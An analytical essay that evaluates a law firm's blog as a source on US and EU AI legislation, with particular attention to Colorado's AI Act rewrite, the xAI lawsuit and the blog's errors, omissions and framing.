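The scope has changed. The lawyers used to cover court cases too, as the title of Inside Privacy's *U.S. Tech Legislative, Regulatory & Litigation Update* (2024) shows, and the mid-2025 edition also covers cryptocurrency. The introductions to the 2026 editions don't mention court cases or cryptocurrency.

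The lawyers are good at explaining how a measure reached its current status, which a table of bills would not show. In the mid-2025 edition, they recounted how the Senate came to reject the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1. Negotiators had agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing general laws on subjects such as child safety, provided those laws did not affect AI disproportionately, but the agreement collapsed before the vote. The lawyers thought a revival that session was unlikely, partly because there was no must-pass bill to attach it to.

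The update is much weaker as a record. It has no searchable table of bills and their status, so a reader who wants to know whether a bill has moved since June has to check the next edition, which may not mention it. The quarterly cutoffs also divide events awkwardly. Covington dates the signing of the Illinois frontier law to July 6, 2026, six days after the second quarter ended. There may be longer gaps too. The blog's "Autonomous Vehicles" page lists the recent updates but has none between the mid-2025 edition and the one for the first quarter of 2026, though Covington could have filed one elsewhere.

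The lawyers also choose which bills to mention. For Colorado, they included HB 1263, on chatbots that talk to children, and HB 1195, on AI in psychotherapy. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, lists others that they left out. HB 1139 regulates health insurers' use of AI when they review claims for treatment. SB 51 requires operating systems to collect a user's age and pass an age range to apps, though it is arguably not an AI law. Governor Polis vetoed HB 1210, which would have banned companies from using surveillance data to set prices or wages by computer. A retailer that uses such software would want to know that the bill reached the governor.

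Data centres are a larger omission from Covington's second-quarter update. States enacted 28 laws on them in the first half of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Covington's figure of at least 35 AI-related bills is therefore a poor measure of how much the states have done about AI.

### Other ways to follow a bill

Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026) is much closer to what most people mean by a tracker. Its timeline shows that the legislature considered SB 189, the bill that replaced Colorado's AI Act, on May 1 and passed it on May 12, and that the governor signed it on May 14. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A reader of Inside Global Tech would have to piece together this sequence from several posts.

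The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), from another law firm, Steptoe, briefly summarizes active AI bills in Congress and groups them under headings such as consumer protection and restrictions on developers and deployers. It is dated August 3, and an earlier edition came out on June 16. It is useful for looking up a federal bill, but it leaves out the states, which have passed most of the new AI laws.

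State legislatures can move too fast for a quarterly summary. Colorado's SB 189, which rewrote the state's AI law, went from introduction to signature in two weeks. MultiState, a government relations firm, writes about state AI bills every week and covered the rewrite in *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revised AI Law After Years of Debate*. Only subscribers can read the full edition, whereas Covington's posts are free.

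Tech Policy Press, a news and analysis site, publishes a free monthly roundup that covers more politics. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and that Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by the same team, described the investigations that Democrats were promising after winning both houses of Congress. Each roundup came out on the first day of the following month.

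### Checking the facts

In the second-quarter 2026 update, Covington's lawyers wrongly dated the enactment of the TAKE IT DOWN Act to April 2025, though they had given the correct date in their mid-2025 update. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. President Trump signed it on May 19, according to both the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signed S. 146 into Law* (2025) and the official text of the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The mistake may have come from the date Congress passed it, which was April 28 according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Websites had a year to set up a system for removing such images, so the error would only have led a company that counted from April to be ready three weeks early.

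The blog's statement that a court "stayed" (paused) Colorado's AI Act is more misleading. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). That same day, Colorado's attorney general, who would have enforced the Act, joined them in asking for a pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also describes a joint request. The judge granted it on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the Act for practical reasons, such as sparing both sides the cost of litigation. The judge did not find that the Act was unlawful or likely to be, though someone who read only that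 a court had stayed it could easily think so.

Covington's lawyers did not mention in the update that the order also applies to any law that replaced the Act in the same legislative session, as SB 189 did. Under the order, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides on that request. If Colorado adopted its rules on December 20, 2026, xAI filed on January 17 and the court ruled on March 1, the attorney general could not investigate an employer for failing to notify job applicants in February, even though the new law would have been in force since the start of January.

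Covington's post on the Colorado Senate's vote, *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Bill to Replace Colorado AI Act* (Shapanka, 2026), also doesn't mention the lawsuit or the order, though it was written at least ten days after the order. It reports only that the attorney general intended to delay enforcement until the rules were ready. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) did warn that xAI's case could delay the new law.

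Three other statements agree with Vivek's summary. Colorado passed HB 1263 and HB 1195, as Covington's lawyers wrote in the update, and SB 189 divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault, as they had said the March draft would. Five facts are too few to give an error rate, and other firms make similar errors. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), for instance, gives May 20 as the date Polis signed SB 189, six days after he actually signed it.

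### Old posts

Covington's March post on the Colorado draft was accurate when it appeared. In early October 2026, the post still described the 2024 Act as "current" and had no note that Colorado had repealed the Act in May. A manager who found the post through a search engine could waste time studying rules that never took effect.

Covington ended the May post by promising to monitor the bill and provide updates. On July 21, more than two months after Polis signed the bill, the copy on American Legal Blogger still described it as on its way to the House. Covington does not seem to have written a separate post about the signing.

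When the lawyers revise a post, they tend to do so within weeks. Covington updated an Inside Global Tech article on satellite phone coverage in April 2023, 20 days after first posting it, and another on FCC equipment rules in late 2025, after eight days. Few law firms go back months later to update a free blog post when the law it describes is gone, so the date at the top of a post is the first thing to check.

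Few other writers appear to treat the blog as a reference work. The news site PYMNTS took its account of the preemption dispute from Covington and had earlier republished part of the robotics article. Citations in official reports or academic work seem to be rare, though they are easy to miss when the same text appears on several sites.

### Two accounts of the Colorado rewrite

Journalists and Covington's lawyers described the same Colorado bill differently. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) reported that legislators meant to replace their AI law with rules "designed to appease the tech industry". After the final vote, Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) reported that companies would no longer have to explain how their systems worked and that the bill weakened the liability provisions. KUNC headlined its report *Colorado's fierce two-year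 fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Covington's lawyers called the March draft a "lighter-touch approach" and the May bill a "narrower statute".

"Lighter-touch" is the more favorable description, and it reflects the point of view of a company that has to comply with the law. But the lawyers also wrote that the draft would repeal the duty of care and drop incident reports, impact assessments and risk management. Their list of what Colorado was giving up was fuller than the one Axios gave.

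Covington's lawyers were also more precise about a change that made the bill weaker than Polis's draft. The draft exempted fraud prevention from the law, except where it involved facial recognition, and the Senate removed that exception. A bank might, for example, turn down a loan because its software decides that the applicant's face does not match the photograph on file. Under the draft, the applicant could probably have asked for an explanation and a human review, but under the Senate's version, the bank could argue that the law did not apply. The lawyers reported the change in two sentences and did not mention how it could affect such applicants.

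Neither Colorado post quotes a job applicant, consumer group or trade union, but neither quotes a company either. The March post traces the rewrite to Polis and other state officials, but does not mention the businesses that had complained about the 2024 Act. Axios reported that these included technology firms and venture capitalists, and that most business leaders were content with the replacement. It also quoted the main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, who said the bill's consumer protections were "not as much as I would have liked". EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) begins with decisions about Coloradans' jobs, health care and housing, while Covington's March post starts with what the draft would require of companies.

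Other firms' alerts suggest that much of this is typical of the format. Some favor business more openly. *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (Lieberman, 2026) calls the old law an "onerous AI compliance regime", and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes a "business-friendly framework" replacing "burdensome governance requirements". MultiState called the old standard on algorithmic discrimination "vague". Covington's March post uses "onerous" only when quoting Trump's executive order. Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) is about as neutral as Covington's posts and lists three of the same duties that the new law drops.

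### Two accounts of the European delay

The contrast is sharper on the EU AI Act. Covington's lawyers, like the Commission, explained the delay to the high-risk rules mainly by pointing to late technical standards. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, wrote for Tech Policy Press about the people the rules were meant to protect. She focused on the exemption for systems already on sale, which Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, called "a loophole". Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave hiring software as an example. Other critics expected companies to rush risky products to market before the deadline.

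Soares also cited research on lobbying by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. These figures help to explain why the Commission was so receptive to complaints about compliance, though they do not prove that business wrote the amendments.

Covington's lawyers did not return to the exemption in their long post of May 2026. An oversight, or a decision to concentrate on what had changed, is a more likely explanation than slant. The companies with most to gain from the exemption are the sort that hire Covington, and they would have wanted to hear about it.

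The critical account is also incomplete. Soares summarised the industry's argument about overlapping rules but quoted no company or trade body. She gave the end of 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities, but the signed law sets it at August 2, 2030.

### The firm's interests

Covington has a clear interest in AI policy. Matthew Shapanka, who helped write both Colorado posts, leads the firm's state policy practice and represents major technology companies on compliance with state AI laws. According to his biography, he also secured a last-minute amendment to a California bill on money transfers for a financial technology client. In its invitation to a briefing, *Impact of Latest Policy Developments on the Tech Industry* (2025), the firm offered insights gained from "representing some of the world's most successful technology companies". The briefing was off the record,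 though the blog later ran a post about it.

That interest can push in different directions. A client that overlooks a duty because it relied on a post may face a penalty, so the firm has good reason to describe duties accurately. Its clients can also want opposite things. Polis's draft would have prohibited contracts that shift the cost of certain discrimination claims between a developer and a deployer. A software company might have regretted losing that protection, while an employer buying its software might have welcomed the ban.

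The clearest sign of a point of view on Inside Global Tech is in a post about cars. In a mid-2026 review of federal vehicle safety, the lawyers saw a rare chance for companies to press for rules that would make vehicles safer "without stifling innovation", and they put "Regulatory Relief" in the headline. A road safety group would have written a different article. The post advises manufacturers on how to use their influence, though the blog's AI posts are seldom so direct.

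On February 25, 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum suspending the security clearances of Covington lawyers who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted him, and ordering a review of the firm's government contracts. Covington's posts on the order against state AI laws show no obvious sign that this made the firm more critical of the administration or more careful not to annoy it. The headline overstated the president's power, but the text described its limits.

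There is no known case of a client changing what a post says. Federal lobbyists must file quarterly reports that name their clients and the issues they lobbied on, so readers can check whether Covington was lobbying Congress on a bill that its lawyers had also written about. The reports don't show which clients only asked the firm for legal advice, and lobbying a state government, such as Colorado's, comes under separate state rules.
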